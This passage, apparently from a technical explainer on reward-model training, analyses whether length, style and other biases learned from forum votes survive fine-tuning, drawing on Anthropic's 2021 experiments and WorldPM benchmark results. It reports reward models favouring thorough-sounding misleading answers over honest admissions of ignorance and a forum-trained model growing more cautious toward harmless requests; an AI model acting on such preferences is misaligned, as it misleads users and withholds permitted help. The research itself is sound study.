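If the correct answer is always one unit shorter, $d = (1, -1)$ and every pair is a counterexample to the bias. The length weight falls almost to zero in two steps and turns negative on the third. It keeps falling because the shorter answer is always the right one in this dataset. With enough steps, the model would penalise a unit of length almost as heavily as a wrong answer.

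Even in these counterexamples, fine-tuning leaves part of the forum's influence in place. The two weights add up to 1.5 at every step, so a correct answer that is also one unit longer than a wrong one keeps exactly the lead it had after the forum stage. The curated data contains no pairs of that kind that could change this lead.

In the mixed data, length varies within pairs but doesn't predict which answer is correct. Fine-tuning on them therefore shrinks the length weight towards zero without passing it, which is usually what a developer wants. The weight shrinks more slowly here, reaching 0.22 after 10 steps and about 0.03 after 100.

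The equal-length data and the mixed data have different effects, though a developer might call both "balanced". Matching the lengths within each pair prevents fine-tuning from adding a length bias, but removing an existing bias requires pairs in which the longer answer loses.

Most real responses differ in length, so curated data will usually move the length weight. Fine-tuning may be less likely to correct other forum preferences. Reddit voters rewarded anecdotes and slang, and if chatbot responses seldom contain either, few curated pairs will differ in them. In the two-feature model, only pairs in which exactly one response has a feature can move that feature's weight. A developer can check how common such pairs are before training. Bharadwaj and colleagues did so for their five features, counting how often both responses in a pair had the feature, neither did, or only one did.

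Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried counterexamples on real preference models. They took pairs in which neither response showed a given bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show it, for example by adding jargon. They still labeled the original preferred response as the better one. They then fine-tuned reward models on the new pairs and some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

Before this training, the models and people differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points in how often they chose the biased version. Afterwards they differed by 10.0 points, and average RewardBench scores had hardly changed. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but only 3.4 points for length.

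For structured formats such as lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen structured responses about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so the counterexamples overcorrected them. The two-feature model predicts this kind of overshoot when every new pair favors the same kind of response. The experiment is only indirect evidence about forum votes, because these models had no known stage of training on forum data, but it suggests that developers should measure a bias before trying to remove it.

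### How slowly training forgets its starting point

In the equal-length example, the length weight never changes, but it matters less as the correctness weight grows. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out how fast this happens. Their theorem applies to a linear model and to separable data, meaning that some set of weights ranks every pair correctly. Curated labels contain contradictions and mistakes, but a model with more features than training pairs can usually fit all the labels.

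On separable data no finite weights minimise the loss, because larger weights always reduce it a little further. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, from any starting point, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ is the smallest set of weights that gives the better response in every pair a lead of at least 1 point. It depends only on the fine-tuning data. The starting weights affect only the remainder $\rho(t)$, which stays bounded for almost all datasets. Since the first term grows without limit, the ratios between the weights eventually depend on the fine-tuning data alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the weights in late training as growing in size while their direction slowly turns.

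The direction changes extremely slowly. After $t$ steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in direction has fallen only in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving that error means squaring the number of steps. In the equal-length example, a correct answer four units shorter than a wrong one starts to score higher after about 55 steps. This takes about 22,000 steps if the correct answer is ten units shorter, and about 485 million if it is twenty units shorter. The training loss is close to zero long before then, and a developer who keeps the version with the lowest validation loss, as Wang and colleagues did, has no reason to continue training.

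The theorem gives a stronger guarantee for features that do vary within the curated pairs. With the mixed data, the length weight goes to zero. If the labels conflict so much that no weights can fit them all, the best weights are finite and long training converges to them, whatever the model learned about those features in the forum stage. In both cases, the influence of the starting weights fades only in the directions that the data cover.

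Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately, lead to a different limit. WorldPM was trained with Adam, so the theorem is only a guide to its behaviour.

Training that holds the model near its earlier weights gives a different answer. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) analyses a model that learns one task after another, with a penalty for moving away from the weights it had before. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) restates the setup, which for preference pairs amounts to minimising

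$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} e^{-w \cdot d} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w - w_{\text{forum}} \rVert^2$$

When the penalty $\lambda$ is very small, the trained weights point in the same direction as the weight vector that is closest to the old weights while giving every new pair a lead of at least 1. Training therefore corrects the old weights only as much as the new pairs require.

If the forum weights are again (0.5, 1.0) on the theorem's scale, fine-tuning on equal-length pairs changes them to (1.0, 1.0), and fine-tuning on pairs with a shorter correct answer changes them to (1.25, 0.25). In the second case, a quarter of the length bias remains even though the shorter answer is correct in every pair. The same pairs reversed the bias in three steps when the weights were unrestrained.

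Preference fine-tuning doesn't normally include this penalty, but a short run at a low learning rate has a broadly similar effect. Either can also hinder fine-tuning when the forum's ranking is badly wrong, as Askell and colleagues found when they pretrained models on deliberately scrambled rankings.

### Short runs, low learning rates and adapters

WorldPM's forum stage took 1,536 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 in batches of 128 pairs, so two passes over 7,000 pairs take about 110 steps. They used batches of 512 for UltraFeedback, where two passes take about 390 steps.

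With Adam, one step usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate. A weight could therefore move by about 0.0046 during WorldPM's forum stage and, if fine-tuning used the same rate, by about 0.0003 during two passes over HelpSteer2. If the forum stage pushed a weight steadily in one direction, fine-tuning could undo about a fourteenth of the change. By the same calculation, fine-tuning with Anthropic's settings could undo one part in 2,000, because training on 5,000 pairs took a two-hundredth as many steps as the forum stage, at a tenth of the learning rate.

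These limits apply only to individual weights. Few weights move steadily in one direction, but billions of small changes can still add up to a large change in score. The arithmetic shows that a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of the forum-trained model, so fine-tuning has to counteract a bias already in them rather than start from scratch.

Low learning rates are now normal, including for models with no forum stage. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which trained reward models on an extended version of HelpSteer2, tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.000003. During development, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used 0.000001 or 0.000004, depending on model size, and made one pass over the data. Developers have good reason to keep rates low, since larger steps could destroy abilities they want to keep.

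Low-rank adapters restrict fine-tuning in another way. They freeze the forum-trained weights and add a learned correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and its correction can depend on only 32 independent directions in the matrix's input.

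A single bias may need only one of those directions, so an adapter could still cancel it. The restriction matters more if fine-tuning has to correct many preferences at once, or if a preference is spread across the network. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for two passes over the data and found that an inherited bias shrank but often persisted. They used the same adapter settings for every model, so the result doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have removed more of the bias.

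### Weight decay

Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This might help the model forget the forum stage, because weights that the curated data never reinforce should fade. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) shows that decay turns the weights into a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count for more. The average reaches back roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\lambda$ is now the decay setting. Language-model training typically uses $\lambda = 0.1$, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025).

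WorldPM used that value in its forum stage. With a learning rate of 0.000003, each step removes 0.00003% of a weight, and the average covers about the last 3.3 million steps. If fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 used the same settings, its 110 steps would remove about 0.003% of each weight left by the forum stage. The length weight in the example would fall from 1.0 to 0.99997.

Stronger weight decay alone would not remove the bias, because it shrinks the correctness and length weights by the same proportion and so leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged. The bias fades only if training on the curated data keeps rebuilding the correctness weight while both weights decay. Even then, the bias would take millions of steps to fade at these settings.

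### Shared features in deep networks

In the two-feature model, equal-length pairs cannot affect the length weight. Deep networks offer no such guarantee, because correctness and length may pass through the same internal features on their way to the score. A small change to the example shows what can happen. Suppose the model first combines the two inputs into one internal feature and then multiplies it by an output weight $v$:

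$$r = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

With $v = 1$ and $b = (0.5, 1.0)$, the model gives the same scores as before. One fine-tuning step on an equal-length pair raises $b_1$ to 0.88. It also raises $v$ to 1.19, because the internal feature helped to identify the correct answer. The weight $b_2$ stays at 1.0, but the model multiplies it by the larger $v$, so the step strengthens the length bias from 1 to 1.19 points per unit of length.

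The same step can also weaken the bias, even though no pair contradicts it. If $b_1$ starts at −0.5, so that the internal feature points away from the correct answer, the step lowers $v$ to 0.69, and a unit of length then adds 0.69 points.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this mechanism in two-layer linear networks with many inputs in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Much as in the simpler model, fine-tuning leaves the internal features unchanged in any direction that the training data don't cover. But all directions share the output layer, so as it adapts to the training data, predictions for inputs in the uncovered directions change too.

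Experiments on image classifiers tested the theory by comparing fine-tuning the whole network with training only the output layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on images like the training data (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy on images unlike it (59% versus 66%). Training the output layer first and then the whole network avoided most of that loss in accuracy and changed the internal features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning alone.

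Kumar and colleagues' reasoning applies to preference models only by analogy. A model that has been through a forum stage already has a trained output layer, while a matched baseline usually starts with a new one. If the analogy holds, the forum-trained model's internal features should change less during fine-tuning. This would preserve the useful things it learned from the votes, but also any bias stored in the same features.

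How much the internal features move in practice is uncertain. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), a mathematical study of pretraining, notes that when the new output layer starts with small weights, most of the adaptation can happen in that layer. More generally, though, full fine-tuning can rotate the features and add directions that the earlier training missed. The first case resembles the two-feature model. In the second, an inherited bias could shrink, grow or become attached to something else.

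WorldPM's results show that fine-tuning on curated data can weaken something the model learned from forum votes. Its accuracy at spotting the planted errors in RM-Bench's chat questions fell from around 90% to between 79% and 85% after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple features are easier to disrupt. If so, a preference for length might also be easier to disrupt, but the fine-tuning that removes it can also weaken the model's ability to spot false statements.

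## Anthropic's 2021 experiments on transfer and unlearning

The theory shows that fine-tuning can leave a forum bias in place, but it doesn't predict how many curated pairs a real model needs to unlearn that bias. Askell and colleagues ran the first controlled experiments on this in 2021. For each model size, they fine-tuned one copy with PMP and one without, so most of their results have a matched baseline. However, they wanted to save on annotation and measured accuracy rather than bias, so their results are indirect evidence about forum tastes. The results are also five years old, and none of the fine-tuning sets compared chatbot responses.

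### Seven model sizes and seven fine-tuning sets

The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Each went through one pass of PMP on Stack Exchange, Reddit, Wikipedia or the mixture of all three.

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned on seven existing datasets. In Learn to Summarize, trained workers picked the better of two summaries of a short article. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday event, so the researchers paired the right continuation with a randomly chosen wrong one. The other five datasets come from a benchmark called Ethics. Four require yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an action is morally acceptable or a claim about fairness is reasonable. The fifth requires judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it.

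Only the summaries resemble the curated comparisons that developers use for chatbots, because a person judges which of two acceptable summaries is better. A bias toward jokes or long answers is less likely to affect results on yes-or-no questions about fairness.

To keep the stages separate, the researchers excluded the subreddit AmItheAsshole from the Reddit data. People use it to ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and it was excluded because it overlaps with one of the Ethics sets.

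### What a shrinking gain means

Every source of PMP data made the 52-billion-parameter model more accurate after fine-tuning, on average across the seven sets. This includes the Wikipedia pairs, which contain vandalism and repairs rather than votes. Part of the benefit must therefore come from general practice at telling good text from bad, not from learning any forum's tastes.

After 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP on the mixture clearly helped models with more than about 1 billion parameters but not smaller ones. In batches of 32, 500 pairs give only about 16 weight updates, so these models still depended heavily on earlier training. After 5,000 pairs, PMP still helped the large models, but less.

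The gain can shrink as curated pairs accumulate even if the forum's influence persists, because the gain is a difference in accuracy between two models and shrinks whenever the baseline catches up. The two-feature model from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose that the forum-trained model starts with weights of 0.5 for correctness and 1.0 for length, that the baseline starts with both at zero, and that both train on pairs matched for length. Before fine-tuning, the forum-trained model ranks every such pair correctly and the baseline is at chance, so the gain is 50 percentage points. A single step raises the baseline's correctness weight to 0.5, so it also ranks every pair correctly and the gain falls to zero. But the forum-trained model's length weight is still 1.0, and the baseline's is still zero.

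Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. If the curated labels also favour long answers, an inherited length bias makes the model more accurate on test pairs from the same dataset, so some of the gain from PMP could come from that bias.

Experiments of this kind can measure how many extra curated pairs a model needs to unlearn forum preferences that the curated labels contradict. Until the model unlearns them, its accuracy lags behind the baseline's. The experiments cannot identify which biases remain after fine-tuning. If the test pairs contain no anecdotes, a model that still scores anecdotes higher will have the same accuracy as one that doesn't.

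### Binarisation

Askell and colleagues found that the form of the forum data affected how well it transferred. In binarisation, their name for the "good" and "bad" labelling described earlier, the model learns which label suits each answer, as a classifier does, and never compares a better answer with a worse one.

After 500 fine-tuning pairs, models pretrained on binarised data were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than models pretrained on ranked data. After 5,000 pairs they were 2 points ahead, though the results varied considerably between fine-tuning sets. The advantage of binarised data surprised some of the researchers, since a preference model is supposed to learn a ranking.

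"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" attributes the better transfer from binarised pretraining to there being less to undo. In this explanation, ranked pretraining gives every text a definite place on a scale, so if the curated labels imply a different order, fine-tuning first has to "unscramble" the old scores. Binarised pretraining teaches the model which features matter without committing it to a firm order.

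A small formula shows why this is plausible. Let $x$ be a text's length, measured from the average, and let $g$ be 1 if "good" stands in front of the text, −1 if "bad" does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose the score is

$$r = w x + u\,g\,x$$

The "good" and "bad" versions of a text differ in score by $2ux$. The term $wx$ is the same in both and cancels, so training on binarised pairs never changes $w$. If better answers tend to be longer, training raises $u$ instead, and the model learns to associate long texts with the label "good". When it later scores two unlabelled summaries, $g$ is 0 and only $w$ counts, so it does not yet give long summaries higher scores, even though it has learned that length goes with votes.

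In a deep network the two terms would share features, so some of the length preference could affect the unlabelled score. The formula still suggests that a binarised forum stage should leave less bias for fine-tuning to correct than a ranked one. This is a prediction, because Askell and colleagues did not measure bias after either kind of pretraining.

Two other differences could explain part of the gap in accuracy. Binarisation doubles the number of pairs, so one pass over the data updates the weights twice as many times. The binarised pairs also resemble those in four of the seven fine-tuning sets. For the yes-or-no Ethics questions, the researchers built each pair from one text with two different labels attached, much as they did in binarisation. Pretraining on binarised pairs may have helped simply by giving the model practice with that format.

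Wang and colleagues write that they kept Anthropic's binary approach for WorldPM, but they describe ordering two answers by votes and applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the pair. Anthropic's term for this is the ranked version. If the unscrambling explanation is right, WorldPM's forum stage, the largest documented, used the form of data that is harder to unlearn.

### The symbol experiment

To test their explanation, Askell and colleagues built an artificial task in which they controlled how far the two stages disagreed. They took all 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, such as AC or PQ, and ranked them randomly from best to worst. Each "text" was one pair repeated several times, and the text whose pair ranked higher counted as better.

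They then made four altered rankings by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. For each altered ranking, they pretrained a model on pairs that followed it, then fine-tuned the model on pairs that followed the original ranking. They fine-tuned another model on pairs that followed the original ranking, without preference pretraining.

The last column of the table is calculated, not measured, and gives the average share of all possible pairs that random swapping would put in the wrong order.

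| Random swaps | Anthropic's description | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Weakly scrambled | about 2% |
| 40 | Moderately scrambled | about 7% |
| 160 | Strongly scrambled | about 23% |
| 640 | Very strongly scrambled | about 45% |

The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more fine-tuning pairs the model needed to reach a given accuracy on new pairs. Past some threshold, a model with preference pretraining needed more pairs than one without it.

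Even the most scrambled ranking had about 55% of pairs in the right order, slightly better than chance. A first stage can therefore do harm without teaching the opposite of what the developer wants, because a confident but nearly unrelated ranking also takes effort to undo. Real mismatches can be about this large. The Reddit-trained model described earlier correctly predicted only 55.1% of Chatbot Arena votes, although some of its errors reflect disagreement among the voters.

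A fifth model went through binarised pretraining, which labelled the top half of the original ranking "good" and the bottom half "bad". It learned about as efficiently as the moderately scrambled model. Askell and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because binarised pretraining worked better than very strong scrambling and worse than weak scrambling.

But the researchers built the binarised data from the original ranking, so it had no errors, unlike the scrambled rankings they compared it with. A fairer test would have binarised the scrambled rankings too. Splitting the most scrambled one in half would have given more than 40% of the symbols the wrong label, and a model trained on those labels might also have done worse than the baseline. The experiment shows that a mismatched ranking is hard to unlearn, but not that binarising it would make it easier.

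Forum biases may be easier to unlearn than these rankings. The symbols have almost nothing in common, so a model has to learn each one's rank separately. After 500 random pairs, about 23% of the symbols would not have appeared, and the model could rank them only from what it learned in pretraining. A preference for longer answers is a single rule that applies to every text, so any pair in which the shorter answer wins counts against it.

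The fine-tuning pairs here, however, came from the same 676 symbols as the pretraining pairs, so enough of them would eventually correct every misplaced symbol. Curated comparisons might not correct every bias learned from a forum, because they may never cover the voters' taste for slang or their treatment of legal questions.

The researchers knew which wrong preferences they had introduced, so they could have measured an inherited bias directly by comparing the fine-tuned model's errors on swapped symbols with the baseline's errors on the same symbols. They reported overall accuracy instead, which shows how quickly a model relearned the ranking but not where its remaining mistakes were.

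### The language-modelling loss

Anthropic's forum stage trained the model on two things at once:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda L_{\text{PM}} + \mu L_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The second is a language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict each next word of the better text. Askell and colleagues compared models with no first stage to models whose first stage used the preference loss alone, the language-modelling loss alone, or both with equal weight, to see what each term contributed. They fine-tuned every model with both losses, so any difference came from the first stage.

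The language-modelling loss alone made little difference, as expected, since it only adds a bit more ordinary pretraining. The preference loss alone helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs, but with more pairs the model did worse than one that had skipped the stage. Only the two losses together helped consistently. The researchers showed this for models pretrained on Reddit and fine-tuned on summaries or HellaSwag, and said they saw similar results with their other datasets.

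This result is the clearest sign in the 2021 experiments that the effects of a forum stage can persist through fine-tuning. The model trained on the preference loss alone started ahead of the baseline and finished behind it. If the curated pairs had overwritten what it learned in the first stage, the two would have finished level, so something from that stage was still holding the model back after the initial benefit had gone.

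Askell and colleagues guessed that the preference loss on its own teaches biased or "trivial" features, such as text length or how often certain words appear, and that predicting words forces the model to learn more about language. They did not test this. A simple test would have measured how strongly each model's scores depended on length before and after fine-tuning.

The guess also fits the data less well than it first seems, because these experiments used binarised pairs by default, and the two texts in such a pair are almost the same length. The model could have used length to predict whether "good" or "bad" suited a text, but the pairs did not directly train it to score longer texts higher.

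Another explanation is that the preference loss damaged the model's knowledge of language. Training on millions of comparisons changes the features the model learned while predicting text, and some could be lost if nothing preserves them. A model with poorer features would also fall behind the baseline as the number of curated pairs grew, and the language-modelling loss would also prevent this. In that case, the forum stage would have done lasting damage to the model's features, but the model would not necessarily have kept the forum voters' preferences.

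Later work on ordinary reward models fits both explanations. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 400,000 comparisons. The researchers kept the part of the network that generates text and trained it to keep imitating the preferred responses. This raised accuracy only from 72.1% to 73.2% on test pairs like the training data, but from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a separate set of comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With only 40,000 training pairs, the gains were 2.7 and 8.4 percentage points respectively.

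Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra loss protects features from distortion and reduces the model's reliance on spurious ones. Their models were not first trained on forum votes, so the work is only an analogy, but it shows that a developer who tests a model only on data like the training set can miss most of the damage.

Wang and colleagues say they trained WorldPM on forum data using the preference loss alone. Anthropic made the opposite choice about the loss, and also about the form of the pairs, and found that both choices affected fine-tuning. Its results therefore can't be assumed to hold for WorldPM without new measurements.

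### Signs of the pretraining source

If fine-tuning leaves a forum's tastes in place, models pretrained on different forums should still disagree afterwards. In one small experiment, Askell and colleagues took a model pretrained on Reddit and another pretrained on Stack Exchange, fine-tuned both on the same summaries and combined them. Combining models helps when they make different mistakes. The researchers had hoped the contrast between the two sites would make the combination useful, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5%.

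The two models seem to have come to judge summaries in much the same way. Their calibration supports this interpretation. After pretraining on Stack Exchange and fine-tuning on summaries, all but the smallest model were very well calibrated on new summaries, so a summary with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. A strong leftover bias that conflicted with the workers' judgements would probably have distorted these figures.

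This is mild evidence for erasure, though only on the kind of text that the fine-tuning data covered. The two models also shared language-model pretraining, which could explain many of their common mistakes. Askell and colleagues do not report what they would have gained by combining two models pretrained on the same forum, so it is hard to judge how small 0.5% is.

Another experiment suggests that something from the first stage did survive. The researchers trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better comments in the Reddit pairs, then replaced the worse comment in each pair with text from this model. The new pairs set human writing against machine writing, so a preference model could do well on them by learning to recognise machine-written text.

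Models pretrained on these pairs did significantly better on HellaSwag after fine-tuning than models pretrained on the original Reddit pairs, and somewhat better on summaries. Results on the Ethics sets were mixed. Askell and colleagues noticed that the gains were larger where the test data contained more machine-written text. Every wrong answer in HellaSwag is machine-written, as are many of the summaries, while the Ethics sets contain none.

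If their suspicion is right, the first stage gave the model a bias against machine-written text, which lasted through fine-tuning and raised the model's accuracy on tests that happened to reward it. Fine-tuning on HellaSwag would not have penalized this bias, because the human-written answer is always the right one in that dataset. The same bias would be of little use for ranking two chatbot responses, since a machine wrote both. Higher accuracy after PMP therefore does not prove that the model has learned to judge quality.

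### The 2022 assistant

Anthropic used the same forum stage a year later for the assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This time the curated data consisted of chatbot responses. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn, which produced about 140,000 comparisons for the main experiments, compared with 5,000 in the earlier tests. The forum stage's benefit had already shrunk once the curated data reached 5,000 pairs, so an obvious next step would have been to check whether it still helped with 140,000.

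The researchers reported no such check, and they did not measure bias before fine-tuning, so they had no baseline to compare with the finished models. The assistant's success shows that a preference model trained partly on forum votes can be useful, but not how much the forum stage contributed.

Anthropic's researchers tested the finished preference models for gender bias. They scored sentences such as "The CEO was a lady" for 76 occupations and 12 matched pairs of gendered words. Swapping a gendered word for its opposite-gender counterpart changed the score no more than swapping it for another word of the same gender, so they concluded that the models had no substantial bias. Without a baseline from before fine-tuning, this test can't show whether fine-tuning removed a bias or the forum data never taught one.

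The same difficulty showed more clearly on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where the largest model was right 86% of the time but confidently wrong on three examples. In all three it preferred a thorough-sounding, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In one, someone asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred several paragraphs with wrong numbers of electors to a short reply that admitted not knowing.

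The model could have learned this from Stack Exchange votes, since an answer that only admits ignorance is unlikely to win many. But it could also have learned it from the crowdworkers, since Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty lowered a response's chance of winning in Anthropic's comparisons. Anthropic's researchers add that people wrote the misleading answer, whereas the preference models had seen only machine-written replies in fine-tuning. A matched baseline could have shown whether the forum stage made this error worse.

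The finished assistant may also have kept some bias from forum votes. The researchers measured how much probability language models gave to popular and unpopular answers on Stack Overflow. Reinforcement learning widened the gap in favour of popular answers, though it made the models worse at predicting both kinds. This is consistent with the preference model passing on voters' tastes, but curated comparisons that reward good answers could have the same effect. Reinforcement learning also concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs, which tends to magnify existing differences.

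The best evidence in the 2022 work that a bias can survive later training is that the assistant and the language model from which it started had very strongly correlated gender associations for the 76 occupations. This led the researchers to worry that their methods might align models only "on the surface", with biases that could reappear in subtler situations. However, this bias came from ordinary text and the test was on a chatbot, so the result is only an analogy for forum bias in a preference model.

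## Comparing fine-tuned models with and without a forum stage

Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM using both chatbot responses and matched baselines. Anthropic's 2021 experiments had matched baselines but no chatbot responses, and its 2022 assistant used chatbot responses without a baseline. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and the RLHFlow set. For each of the six combinations of size and dataset, they trained one preference model starting from WorldPM, which had been through the forum stage, and one starting from the ordinary language model, which had not.

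The researchers measured accuracy and did not test for specific preferences of forum voters, so their results are indirect evidence. But they published accuracy scores with and without style control, and the difference roughly measures how much length and formatting skew each model's ratings.

### Gains in accuracy

Each model was scored on 18 tests. The paper calls eight of them objective, meaning that one response is right and the other wrong, as with solutions to mathematics or programming problems. The table shows averages of the published style-controlled scores and how many percentage points the forum stage added.

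| Fine-tuning set | 7B, all tests | 7B, objective tests | 72B, all tests | 72B, objective tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| RLHFlow | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The forum stage raised accuracy most when the larger model, with 72 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on the smallest curated set, HelpSteer2. It raised that model's accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% on RM-Bench's programming questions and from 69.9% to 77.2% on competition mathematics. The paper lists the first gain as 14% because it reports relative changes.

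When the same model was fine-tuned on RLHFlow, the forum stage raised its competition mathematics score by 3.7 points but lowered its score on RM-Bench's mathematics questions by 1.6. It lowered 7 of the model's 18 scores in all. Wang and colleagues suggest that WorldPM added less here because RLHFlow is large and of high quality. As in Anthropic's experiments, the smaller gain may only mean that the model without a forum stage has caught up.

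The forum stage helped most with programming and mathematics, probably because Stack Overflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange supply most of Stack Exchange's content. On Chatbot Arena votes, it added only 0.6 to 1.9 points.

In one test, fine-tuning almost completely overwrote an ability from the forum stage. It weakened WorldPM's ability to spot the planted errors in RM-Bench's chat questions. After fine-tuning on each curated set, the 72-billion-parameter model scored within 1.2 points of its baseline, a difference of one or two questions. The baselines scored between 80% and 86%. Even the 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 removed WorldPM's advantage.

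But the same 7,000 pairs left a similar ability intact. OffsetBias tests whether a model can reject well-written responses that are wrong or off topic. WorldPM scored about 90% on it before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model still scored 89.8%, while its baseline scored 83.1%. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, its lead was only 0.8 points, and after RLHFlow it trailed the baseline by 0.4. How much fine-tuning erases therefore depends on the curated set and the ability tested, so a developer can't infer from one test that the forum's influence has gone.

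### More forum training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more forum training leads to a better fine-tuned model. They saved the 72-billion-parameter model after 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs and fine-tuned each version on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. The first 5 million pairs improved the results substantially. Beyond that, accuracy on questions with known answers improved most consistently, while results that depended on the preferences of people or AI judges fluctuated considerably. They nevertheless conclude that more forum training helped.

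These three versions could have been a good test of inherited style bias, but the researchers reported this experiment's accuracy scores only with style control, which removes much of the difference the test would need to measure. WorldPM's preference for length weakened as its forum training went on, so if some of that preference survived fine-tuning, the version with 5 million pairs should have shown more of it than the version with 15 million.

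The versions also come from before and after a sudden drop in training loss, which occurred at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues inferred from this drop that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but they do not report a matching jump in accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Caution about harmless questions

During forum training, WorldPM seemed to become more cautious about harmless requests that looked dangerous. If that caution persisted after fine-tuning, the forum-trained models should be worse than their baselines at choosing a useful answer to such a request over a refusal.

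*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has separate safety questions for harmless and harmful requests, but the WorldPM paper's appendix mistakenly labels the harmful ones "Response". In RM-Bench, the "should-response" set has 157 harmless requests, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right choice is the response that answers. The "should-refuse" set has 284 harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and the right choice is the refusal.

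The "Response" column must cover the harmless requests, because one model's published score in it is 90.45%, which is 142 out of 157, and no score out of 284 rounds to that figure. The table gives style-controlled accuracy, first without the forum stage and then with it.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, HelpSteer2 | 90.5 → 94.0 | 99.7 → 99.3 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 96.5 → 96.8 | 98.9 → 98.9 |
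| 7B, RLHFlow | 93.0 → 96.2 | 98.6 → 99.1 |
| 72B, HelpSteer2 | 95.5 → 97.1 | 99.7 → 99.1 |
| 72B, UltraFeedback | 98.4 → 98.4 | 98.6 → 98.2 |
| 72B, RLHFlow | 98.4 → 97.1 | 96.8 → 97.2 |

On harmless requests, the forum stage improved the smaller model's score with every curated set. The score fell only for the larger model with RLHFlow, by two requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that WorldPM's caution may explain the 72-billion-parameter models' mixed results on safety tests generally, but these scores do little to support this.

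However, the test would not show whether a fine-tuned model still prefers milder forms of caution, such as unnecessary warnings or vaguer advice. It compares a full answer with a refusal, and most models get nearly every question right.

The choice of curated set affected scores on RMB's harmlessness test much more than the forum stage did. Among the 72-billion-parameter baselines, the model fine-tuned on RLHFlow scored 60.5% and the one fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 scored 69.4%. Adding the forum stage raised or lowered the larger models' scores by about a percentage point at most.

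### Errors caused by length and formatting

Without the forum stage, the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 chose correctly on 51.9% of RM-Bench's chat questions, barely better than guessing. With style control, its accuracy was 78.3%. The 26.4-point gap indicates how poorly the model's own use of length and formatting matches the correct answers.

The next table gives this gap for three tests in which the worse response has a deliberate or subtle flaw. The gaps are calculated here from the paper's published scores and are not reported in the paper. Chat-Hard is the part of RewardBench that includes well-written but subtly flawed responses.

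| Test | Fine-tuning set | 7B without forum stage | 7B with forum stage | 72B without forum stage | 72B with forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat | HelpSteer2 | 26.4 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| RM-Bench Chat | UltraFeedback | 22.9 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| RM-Bench Chat | RLHFlow | 25.2 | 15.9 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| OffsetBias | HelpSteer2 | 15.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| OffsetBias | UltraFeedback | 8.7 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
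| OffsetBias | RLHFlow | 9.9 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Chat-Hard | HelpSteer2 | 18.8 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| Chat-Hard | UltraFeedback | 16.0 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Chat-Hard | RLHFlow | 15.5 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 9.2 |

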